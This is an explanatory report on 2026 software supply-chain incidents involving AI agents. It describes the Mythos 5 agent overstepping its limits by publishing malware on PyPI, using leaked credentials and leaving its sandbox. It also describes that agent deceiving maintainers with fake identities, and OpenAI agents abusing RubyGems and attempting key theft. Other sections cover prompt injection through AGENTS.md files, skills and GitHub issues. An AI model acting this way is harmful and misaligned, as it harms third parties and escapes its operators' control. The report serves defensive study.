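Forever Security then ran the attacker's file in an isolated environment, where Codex installed and ran the malware. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of the company's tests, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026). A similar attack worked on Claude Code.

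The report's subtitle says that attackers are placing these files on computers "from the Web". Forever Security showed that a web page can do this but couldn't determine how the file reached its customer. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) makes the same distinction between what is possible and what is known to have happened, and advises people never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they don't control.

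Running agents in the Downloads folder seems to be common. About half of Forever Security's customers had done so, and Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there. Many people could therefore be exposed to such a file, but the company reports finding one on only a single machine.

CodingEagles, a small software firm, reports in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that a malicious npm package took over its coding agent through prompt injection (text that a model mistakes for instructions). The firm says the attack then spread harmful code to at least eight of its projects. If so, the code ran and did real damage, but CodingEagles is the only source. The agent's role is also hard to determine, because malware running on a developer's computer can usually edit other projects without an agent's help.

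### Cloned skills

Attackers can also supply instructions through skills, which people install from public registries much as they install packages. In July 2026 an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and listed them on the registry skills.sh under a similar name. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened next.

The copies were harmless when they appeared on July 5, and began to collect installs. On July 11 the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, so a quick look at them would not have revealed the attack. An agent would open the guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip.

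The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Outside researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks, until Zenity Labs reported them. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub then removed them within 12 hours. One attacker is a small sample, but the difference suggests that far fewer people were checking skills than packages.

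By August 2 the skills showed more than 1.7 million combined installs. Zenity Labs warns that this is not the number of people who installed them. Several of the skills had almost 300,000 installs each, which is consistent with people usually installing the whole set and being counted once for each skill. Automated installs may also have inflated the total, since one skill had 2,264 installs on the day it first appeared, three days after the attacker set up the account.

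Even a genuine install did not necessarily run the malware, because the agent also had to open the setup guide and follow it. The campaign had wide exposure, and Zenity Labs saw credentials being collected in its own tests, but it doesn't know how many real users lost any.

Broader counts also measure only exposure. In February 2026, Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, a registry for the AI agent OpenClaw. It later found 824 among more than 10,700, so the share fell from 12% to about 8% as the registry grew. The security company ESET examined roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and classified more than 3,000 as malicious, or about 1 in 300, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). ESET classified about 25,000 more as "suspicious", so the count could be several times higher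 under a broader definition.

### The Cline release

In February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorized version of Cline, a popular coding agent, on npm. The attacker had probably obtained the publishing token through a different agent that Cline's developers used.

In December 2025, Cline's developers set up Claude to read and sort the problem reports filed on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands. Cline acknowledges in its *Postmortem* (2026) that an attacker could therefore hide instructions in a report and, through a weakness in the project's automated builds, reach the credentials for publishing new releases.

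Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it on January 1. The timeline in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) lists several further attempts to reach Cline, none of which received a useful reply. Khan published the details on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token.

The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all. But one token still worked, and on February 17 someone used it to publish the unauthorized version, which stayed up for about eight hours.

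The release installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program, on users' computers without asking them, and changed nothing else. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads, some of which may have come from scanners. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, which suggests that the code ran on real machines. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* notes that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. The confirmed harm is thus unwanted software and the work of removing it, though an attacker could have used the same token to publish something much more harmful.

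The evidence that the attacker got in through Claude is circumstantial. In a separate copy of the project, Claude followed Khan's planted instructions every time. Cline's release system also had suspicious failures between January 31 and February 3. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a reconstruction from public GitHub records, lists a series of test reports that one account opened and closed on January 31. Khan calls the agent "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. However the attacker got in, the release was possible only because a token still worked eight days after Cline tried to revoke it.

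The security company StepSecurity noticed that someone had published the release by hand from a user account, whereas Cline normally used an automated system. Unlike earlier versions, the release also lacked provenance, a signed record of where and how it was built.

*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the code editor Cursor's extension marketplace offered a backdoored version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on October 29. Anthropic's own copies were unaffected. Anyone who installed or updated the extension from Cursor's marketplace during those hours may have received the backdoored version, but there is no public count of how many people did.

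## Incident reports of agents that published harmful packages

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents published harmful packages. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI during a security test, and agents run by OpenAI flooded RubyGems with more than 2,000 packages. The agents were working on other tasks, and as far as anyone knows, no outsider had hijacked them and nobody had told them to use a public registry. Anthropic has published the transcript and a long analysis of the PyPI run, but outside researchers had to reconstruct the RubyGems incident from the agents' packages.

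### Malware on PyPI

Anthropic tests how well its models can carry out cyberattacks. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the first account of an exercise in which Mythos 5 had to attack a made-up company. The prompt said that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it could reach the real internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look, and the model ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

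Mythos 5 found that the made-up company's setup instructions for new developers included a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI. It decided to publish malware under that name and wait for the company's systems to install it. The researchers who registered unclaimed names from companies' `llms.txt` files had exploited the same weakness, but with harmless packages. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible. If they did, the plan made sense for a simulated registry, and the model's mistake was to carry it out on a real one.

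According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model settled on the plan by about action 70 of the 1,881 in the transcript, but did not publish the package until around action 1,400. In between, it spent most of its time trying to open a PyPI account. It needed an email address for the account and a phone number for the email address, so it tried to get money for a phone number by using payment credentials and searching for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found an email service it could use, opened the account and published three versions of the package.

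Fifteen systems installed the package. In July, Anthropic said only that these were real systems and that one was a security company's malware scanner. By September, Anthropic believed that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. There is therefore no sign that an ordinary developer installed it, which is unsurprising because the only known recommendation for it was in a fictional document.

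The incident still did harm. One company's scanner leaked the company's credentials while installing the package, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. When the model published the malware, it did not know the company existed.

Anthropic first said the package stayed up for roughly one hour, then said about 90 minutes in its September assessment, and a day later corrected that to less than an hour. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. The session ran out of time while the model was preparing another malicious package.

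Anthropic discovered the PyPI incident only when it reviewed its own tests. It began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. By July 24, Anthropic had found the PyPI incident and two others in which Claude models had attacked real organizations. It told the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

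### Whether the model knew the registry was real

Mythos 5 suspected that it was using the real PyPI, but convinced itself otherwise. While trying to register, it wrote that the site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that publishing malware on the real PyPI would be an attack on real people's software, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it did not recognize the organizations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that someone had staged them. When the scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted parts of the exercise.

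In July, Anthropic largely took this reasoning at face value. It called the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the prompt had told the models they had no internet access. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic still blamed a failure of operational security but also cited two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

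In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning, because Claude read evidence in ways that justified what it was doing, and to recklessness, because it kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

Several experiments of varying strength support this explanation. In one, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action on its own, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In the original run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address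 whether they were real in the rest.

The 79% and 1% are not quite comparable, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt's false statement about internet access. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the original model's trust in the prompt, which was reasonable at first, rather than a bias toward finishing the task.

A second experiment deals better with that problem. Anthropic returned to the point just before the model committed to uploading the package, added stronger signs that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it took actions outside its test environment about 45% of the time with or without the added signs, so it could evidently suspect that it was about to attack a real system and still go ahead.

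In replays where Anthropic added a line stating that the server was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package to it. In 22% of those replays, however, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. This is partly reassuring, but real systems seldom come with such a notice.

The model's own recent actions also seem to have made it more likely to continue. Anthropic replayed points near harmful actions with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were within its scope. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since.

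Anthropic also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in as many as 88% of its answers shortly after committing to the plan, but almost never by the time it published the package. It acknowledged harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, and 13% otherwise. These answers are hard to interpret because Anthropic found that the wording of a question could change the reply.

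Evidence from inside the model is weaker still. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. Of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called its environment simulated, 44 had a description suggesting the environment was real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. The company found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning, though it questions whether the stated belief was entirely genuine. The evidence better supports the view that the model was careless about a possibility it had already identified.

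Anthropic is judging its own product, and it relied on other language models to classify much of the material. It has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published any findings yet.

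### Possible causes in training

Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning. One contributing factor it suggests is that much of a model's training takes place in imitations of websites and applications, so a model that is unsure may lean toward thinking that its surroundings are fake. In about 0.025% of the training episodes for Mythos 5, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were fake. The websites in those episodes were fake, but a model that learns to behave badly whenever it believes this will do damage when it mistakes a real website for an imitation.

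The other factor is Anthropic's decision to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without a certain set of tasks. These tasks were impossible to complete legitimately, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic also trained a version with the tasks, but employees found the version without them much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now thinks the tasks were not particularly to blame for laziness and that removing them was a mistake.

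In a later comparison, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, while the released model averaged about 4.1. This supports Anthropic's explanation, although the comparison used 12 simulated scenarios that Anthropic designed to bring out this behavior.

The finding fits Matter's experiments, in which agents faked packages they could not obtain unless they were clearly forbidden to and had an easy way to give up. It also fits another of Anthropic's incidents, in which an unreleased research model lost access to its assigned target and broke into a stranger's system. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the target disappeared, with instructions that let the model end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time.

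### The flood on RubyGems

RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts on May 12, 2026, after unknown users had submitted more than 2,000 packages over two days. Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team called it "a major malicious attack" and wrote that hundreds of packages were involved, most aimed at RubyGems itself and some carrying exploits. The team reported on May 13 that the attack had stopped and that it had removed more than 500 malicious packages. It reopened sign-ups on May 16.

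The security company Socket examined a group of more than 150 packages and found that they stored information copied from the websites of British local governments. The Hacker News wrote in May that the goal was unclear because the information was already public, according to its later article *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026).

On September 11, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a report by the nonprofit Nightingale Collective, that a large group of OpenAI's internal agents had submitted the packages. They dated the first package to May 5 and the main wave to May 11 and 12. The agents submitted five more packages in late May and another 83 on June 18, after RubyGems had reopened sign-ups.

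The agents appear to have used the RubyGems registry to fetch and store web pages. Their packages were not traps like those typosquatters set. Many had names made of random-looking letters and numbers, which no programmer would type by accident and no model would be likely to recommend. The agents' activity burdened the people who run RubyGems and anyone who wanted to open an account more than people who install Ruby packages.

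### Tracing the packages to OpenAI

Kitts and colleagues had several kinds of evidence, of varying strength. They ran some of the packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classified them as entirely AI-generated. This result is weak evidence of who was responsible, because people also use AI to write malicious code, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't link the packages to OpenAI in particular.

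Hundreds of the package names contained "oai", a common abbreviation for OpenAI. Fifteen packages listed "oai" as the author, and one listed a contact address beginning with "openai". This is more specific evidence of a link to OpenAI, but anyone can type those letters, including someone who wants to blame the company.

The strongest evidence came from another incident, in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki and used it as a message board to share answers and techniques for a timed task that involved looking things up on the web. OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. The agents on RubyGems looked for similar documents by the same methods. For example, 1,397 of the packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. The main wave of packages also began on May 11, the same day as the first known attempt to edit a wiki.

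The agents that returned to RubyGems in June match the wiki agents most closely, because they accessed 49 of the same files. For the main wave in May, Kitts and colleagues found only similar files and methods. Willison (2026), in a post named after the report, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, considers the similarity to the wiki incident the most convincing part of the case.

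OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes its statement that the agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". OpenAI said it was still investigating as part of a wider review of what its agents do during training and evaluation.

### Benign tasks, disputed methods

The researchers report that the agents ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a site that builds documentation for Ruby packages, and tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys through a flaw that was unknown at the time. A stolen key could let an attacker act on a user's behalf, so a successful theft could have threatened genuine packages. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the attempt worked. According to Willison, RubyGems did not fix the flaw until more than two months later.

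The two accounts can both be true, because OpenAI's statement is about what the agents were trying to achieve and the researchers' findings are about how they went about it. An agent asked only to find a council document could still break into a server to get it. In the statement Muncaster quotes, OpenAI neither confirms nor denies that the agents ran code on RubyDoc.info's servers or tried to steal keys.

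One agent seems to have viewed its work less favorably than OpenAI did. Willison quotes a comment it left in its code, which begins "malicious crawler/exfil" and then names documents from Southwark, a London borough. "Exfil" is short for exfiltration, the removal of data without permission. The comment suggests that this agent recognized its method as something an attacker would do, but a single comment can't show how the other agents reasoned.

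Kitts and colleagues say they don't know why OpenAI's agents chose this strategy, because they analyzed only the public packages and had no access to what the agents wrote while they worked, which OpenAI holds. Anthropic could run its experiments on Mythos 5 only because it had the full transcript and the model. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its agents thought they were in a simulation, misunderstood what they were allowed to do, or considered the matter at all.

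Four months passed between the main wave and the report. Muncaster writes that, as far as the Nightingale Collective could learn from people in the RubyGems community, OpenAI had never told them that its agents were responsible. Willison sees two explanations, both bad in his view: either OpenAI had failed to find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and kept quiet. The quoted statement doesn't include the date OpenAI found out, so it's unclear from the statement which explanation is correct.

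Anthropic was also slow to discover what its models had done. It found the first three incidents in late July, though the earliest dated from April. The fourth went unnoticed from January until at least August. The clearer difference is that Anthropic notified, or tried to notify, the organizations in the first three incidents within days of finding them.

### An attempted backdoor

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent was working on another capture-the-flag exercise, this time with internet access that AISI had deliberately provided. It researched the project's maintainers, proposed a change containing malicious code, and used invented identities to press for approval. The Hacker News' *Claude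 Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project* (2026) adds that the agent kept this up for 34 hours and that the project had no connection to the test. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its change, and posted support from a second account. The maintainer rejected the change, which could otherwise have reached people who downloaded the genuine software. AISI found no resulting harm and can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. In the PyPI run, by contrast, Anthropic saw no attempt to hide evidence.

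### Capability and propensity

The incidents are good evidence of what agents can do. Mythos 5 recognized that it could exploit an unclaimed package name, obtained an account, published working malware and used what it stole, all without human help. But the techniques were mostly basic, and a person with modest skills could have done the same. The agent was notably persistent, spending more than 1,000 actions on getting past a sign-up form. The attempt to exploit an unknown flaw in RubyGems suggests greater technical skill, although nobody has shown that it succeeded.

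Propensity, or how readily a model does such things when it can, is harder to judge from single cases. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents in which the model could solve the task only by going outside its permitted scope, and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting a backdoored package, faking an identity or breaking into someone else's system. In a separate test with ordinary coding and data tasks, it counted attempts to get out of the sandbox, the closed environment the model was supposed to stay in. The table shows the share of runs with each kind of behavior, with models in the order Anthropic lists them.

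| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic presents Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as improvements on Mythos 5, and the table supports this. But both had higher rates of severely harmful actions than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. On that measure, Mythos 5 looks unusually reckless among several models that misbehave fairly often, and the results don't suggest steady progress. Attempts to leave the sandbox did decline in the newest models. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave, but Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.

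The absolute rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated auditor ran the scenarios and adjusted them to draw out bad behavior. Also, whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors.

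A model's suspicion that it is in a test can also affect the results, because it may behave worse if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or better if it thinks someone is judging it. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were in an evaluation.

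Anthropic's first comparison between models shows why a single run is weak evidence of how a model behaves. In July, Anthropic noted with cautious optimism that its most recent model had stopped once it realized its target was real. In September, the company replayed that moment many times, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

### How often it happens

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six (about one in 23,500) in which a model had broken into real systems. Only one of the six involved publishing a package. The later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

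Most of the 141,006 runs probably gave the model no chance to do any harm, which makes these figures less reassuring. They were runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic has not published how many had a live connection, or how many had both a live connection and a task that was hard to solve as intended. A useful rate would count only the runs with both. The first search also missed an incident, so finding nothing in a large automated search doesn't prove that nothing happened.

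The rate of unsanctioned actions depends heavily on which runs are examined. In AISI's exercise, which gave every agent open internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is thousands of times higher than the rate in Anthropic's own review. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs, and the five other models took none in a combined 44 runs.

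AISI's rates apply only to an unusual situation. The agents were told to attack something, their developers' safety filters were off, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise appear to have no legitimate solution. AISI notes that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior. The comparison between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is also uncertain because, according to The Hacker News, the report doesn't establish that the models ran under matching conditions.

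The share of agents that misused the registry in the RubyGems incident is unknown because OpenAI has not published how many agents were working or how many left the registry alone. The 2,000 packages also may not represent 2,000 separate decisions to misuse it. The wiki agents shared techniques, and if the RubyGems agents did the same, one agent's discovery could have led to most of the packages. AISI likewise warns that the 19 unsanctioned actions it counted came from a few connected chains of behavior.

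The RubyGems agents show that this behavior also occurs outside exercises in which a model is told to attack. If OpenAI's description is correct, their task was to look up public information, which is much closer to everyday use. But these were internal agents, and there is no comparable report of a publicly available agent flooding a registry on its own initiative. Such a case could be hard to recognize. The RubyGems packages were public for four months before anyone publicly linked them to OpenAI, even though hundreds had the company's initials in their names.

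## Threat reports on people who use AI to attack registries

Reports about people who deliberately use AI to attack registries often merge three claims: that a model wrote a malicious package or its documentation, that malware used AI tools already on the victim's computer, and that an agent ran much of the attack. Researchers can check whether malware calls an AI tool by examining a copy of it. The other two claims are hard to confirm without the attacker's logs or records from the company that runs the model.

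Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products and so have a commercial reason to present AI as a growing threat. That doesn't make their measurements wrong, and one of these companies, Wiz, published some of the least alarming figures.

### The Nx compromise

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool with about six million installs a week. They had stolen an npm publishing token through a flaw in the project's automated builds, according to *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account by Strumpflohner. The packages stayed up for four hours, or just over five according to StepSecurity. The malicious versions collected keys and tokens during installation and posted them publicly on the victims' GitHub accounts.

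The malware also looked for three AI assistants (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and prompted any it found to search the computer for files worth stealing. StepSecurity called this the first documented case of its kind. The evidence that AI was involved is direct, because the malware contained the instructions to the assistants and the public uploads contained the results.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* uses those uploads to measure how well the AI step worked. More than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and Wiz collected data on over a thousand of these cases. About half the victims had at least one AI assistant installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limits on folder access blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

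The AI step exfiltrated files in under a quarter of cases. It produced more than 20,000 files, but they contained fewer than 100 working secrets. The whole attack leaked over 2,000, so ordinary code must have collected the great majority. The two counts may not cover the same victims, but on these figures AI contributed about one secret in 20 at most. The attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens, also collected by ordinary code, to make more than 6,700 private repositories public.

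Wiz's earlier report, *s1ngularity*, said that the AI step had succeeded "in hundreds of cases". That is consistent with the later count of 250 cases in which files leaked, but the report left out the total number of victims, which made the AI sound much more effective than it was.

Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* argues that the attackers would have done better without AI. They could have written and tested the search code in advance, and using AI probably left a trail of requests in the AI companies' records. The attackers may have hoped to avoid detection, since an assistant is a trusted program and its commands vary between runs. Wiz suspects they mostly did it for the novelty. A month earlier, someone had slipped instructions into Amazon Q's code editor extension that told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. The attacker got the command wrong, and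 according to Amazon it never ran successfully on customers' systems.

Both attacks relied on the assistants of 2025. Current assistants are much better at long searches, so the same idea might work better now, unless they also refuse more often. ESET reported in July 2026 that malware of this type was still rare, and thought the models' safeguards were probably slowing its adoption. Its main example, PromptSpy, is an Android program that uses Gemini to interpret the phone's screen and is unrelated to package registries. ESET also mentions the first AI-powered ransomware, from 2025. This may be PromptLock, which Wiz notes turned out to be an academic project.

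### Worms that reached coding tools

Several worms (malware that spreads by itself) moved through package registries in 2026 by stealing publishing tokens and using them to release infected versions of more packages. Some involved AI tools, but in a different way from the Nx malware.

The Miasma worm affected 121 code repositories, according to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, published in June. It planted settings files that made a developer's tools start the worm when the developer opened a project or began an agent session, usually after a single prompt asking whether to trust the folder. The tools included Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, the ordinary code editor VS Code, and three package managers, among them npm. The coding agents launched the worm just as VS Code did, without a model having to find anything or make a decision. Miasma is therefore evidence that attackers see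 coding agents as a useful place to hide, but not that AI made the worm more capable.

In September, attackers published infected versions of MemOS, software that gives AI agents a memory, on both npm and PyPI. According to the Taiwanese news report *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026), the npm version ran whenever the agent OpenClaw started or searched its memory. On each search, the malware also received the text of the user's current request, which could contain private information. The malware included functions for publishing more copies of itself, but nobody had seen it spread from its first victims, so the word "worm" in the report's title describes what the attackers seem to have intended. Here too, the agent was a source of secrets and did none of the attackers' work.

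### Packages that look machine-written

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* covers both North Korean attacks and attackers' use of AI. Amazon's security team published the report on July 29, 2026, according to the news site MeriTalk, and Amazon revised it in August. It attributes the compromise of four npm packages to one group, with medium confidence, because the attacks shared code and methods. One of the four, axios, has more than 100 million downloads a week. In three of the cases, including axios, the attackers got in by deceiving a trusted maintainer.

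Reviewers used to catch many malicious packages because the text was in broken English, the documentation was thin, or the code came from earlier malware. Amazon argues more generally that attackers can now use AI to generate clean code, convincing documentation and fictitious maintainers, and to rewrite every copy of a package so that no fixed pattern matches them all.

This is plausible, but Amazon doesn't name or count the packages that AI wrote, or explain how it identified them. It also doesn't say that the North Korean group used AI, though readers could easily think so because the report covers both subjects. Amazon also writes that attackers are creating malware "for AI reviewers to approve". It then predicts that hidden instructions to AI scanners will become more common, but gives no example of one.

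Other reports do name a package, but their reasoning can be weak. Bansal's *Malicious npm Package Targets Claude AI Users via Supply Chain Attack* describes a package that uploaded files from a folder belonging to Claude users. The attacker had exposed a GitHub token, and Bansal takes this carelessness as a sign that AI wrote the malware with little human supervision, although people were leaking their own tokens long before AI could write code.

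Tidy comments and fluent documentation aren't much better as evidence. Many honest programmers now have AI write their code, so an attacker who does the same may only be following common practice. Even if AI did write a package, the attacker might have been able to write it without help. Persuasive documentation like PromptMink's could be the work of a model, a person or both.

Speed and volume are even weaker evidence that an attacker used AI. In late 2025, AWS found 150,000 npm packages from a campaign to collect cryptocurrency rewards meant for open-source developers, but an ordinary script could do this. In May 2026, a worm published 84 malicious files across 42 packages in six minutes, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Eight days later, another wave produced 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, which the SANS Internet Storm Center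 calls the worm campaign's largest burst in a single hour. A worm that has a publishing token can work this fast without AI.

### Campaigns credited to agents

In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw sent pull requests that exploited weaknesses in open-source projects' automated builds, which often hold the credentials for publishing packages. The account called itself an "autonomous security research agent" and said it ran on Claude Opus 4.5. This is the best-known claim that an agent ran an attack on open-source projects.

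Counts of the bot's successes vary. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that it ran code in five of seven targeted repositories. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, counts six targeted projects and confirms that the bot ran code in three repositories. Cohen also lists two malicious releases of an editor extension, so the attack reached software that people install.

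Sources also disagree about how independent the attacker was. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory from OpenSSF, calls the campaign autonomous, while Cohen writes "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Pillar Security, which published an overview of Cohen's findings, lists the model only as "claimed". This caution is sensible because a person could have written the account's description. Datadog, one of the targets, found malicious reports and pull requests in two of its repositories. It also describes the attacker as an AI agent, though a target usually can't see who or what decided to send an attack.

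A second campaign, prt-scan, followed in March and April. According to Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor*, someone used six GitHub accounts to send more than 500 malicious pull requests, over 475 of them from one account in 26 hours. Wiz infers that AI was involved because the pull requests came so quickly and their code suited each project and followed the usual conventions of its language.

The speed of the campaign is unreliable evidence of AI use. Wiz reports about seven pull requests an hour, but its figure of 475 in 26 hours works out to about 18 an hour, and a script could manage either rate. The way the pull requests were adapted to each project is better evidence, because without AI the attacker would have had to write something different for each kind of project. However, a few templates could have handled some of that variation, and the attacker often put a file for one programming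 language into a project written in another. AI probably helped, but Wiz can't say how much of the campaign AI ran.

Fewer than 10% of the attempts succeeded. Most successes were against small hobby projects and exposed only temporary credentials, though the attacker also stole some longer-lasting keys and compromised two npm packages that shared a maintainer. Well-known projects blocked the attack, in some cases because a person had to approve a new contributor's code before it could run. Wiz doesn't give separate success rates for the early waves, which used crude scripts, and the later ones, which used the more adaptable code. Comparing those rates might have shown whether AI helped.

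AI companies have better evidence because they can see what users asked their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. This case of an agent running an attack is much better documented than hackerbot-claw, but the target was an online service, not a package registry.

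The same report supports part of Amazon's argument about appearances. A Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild anything that was detected until it passed. That group also attacked its targets by routes other than packages, but the method would threaten any registry scanner that relies on recognizing known code.

Anthropic's records have limits too. Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, and says that it chose these cases because they were notable, not typical. Another of its analyses covers 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, but this leaves out everyone it failed to catch. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that it detects misuse. It defines the benefit to attackers, which it calls uplift, as how much more harm they did with AI than they would have done without it. It has to estimate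 the harm they would have done without AI, because its records cover only what they did with it.

### Whether attacks have become more common or more successful

Attacks on software packages have probably become more common, but nobody has shown that AI is the reason. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* counts 14 campaigns in 2025 and 37 in the first half of 2026. *Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026*, which Malik (2026) wrote for the security company Rubrik, counts more than 400 incidents between January and late July 2026. The periods are nearly the same, so most of the tenfold difference must come from what each company counts and where it looks.

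Phoenix Security's list is also far from complete. It has 497 malicious package versions for the first half of 2026, fewer than the 639 in the May 19 burst alone. A company that adds sources or searches more thoroughly will find more attacks even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

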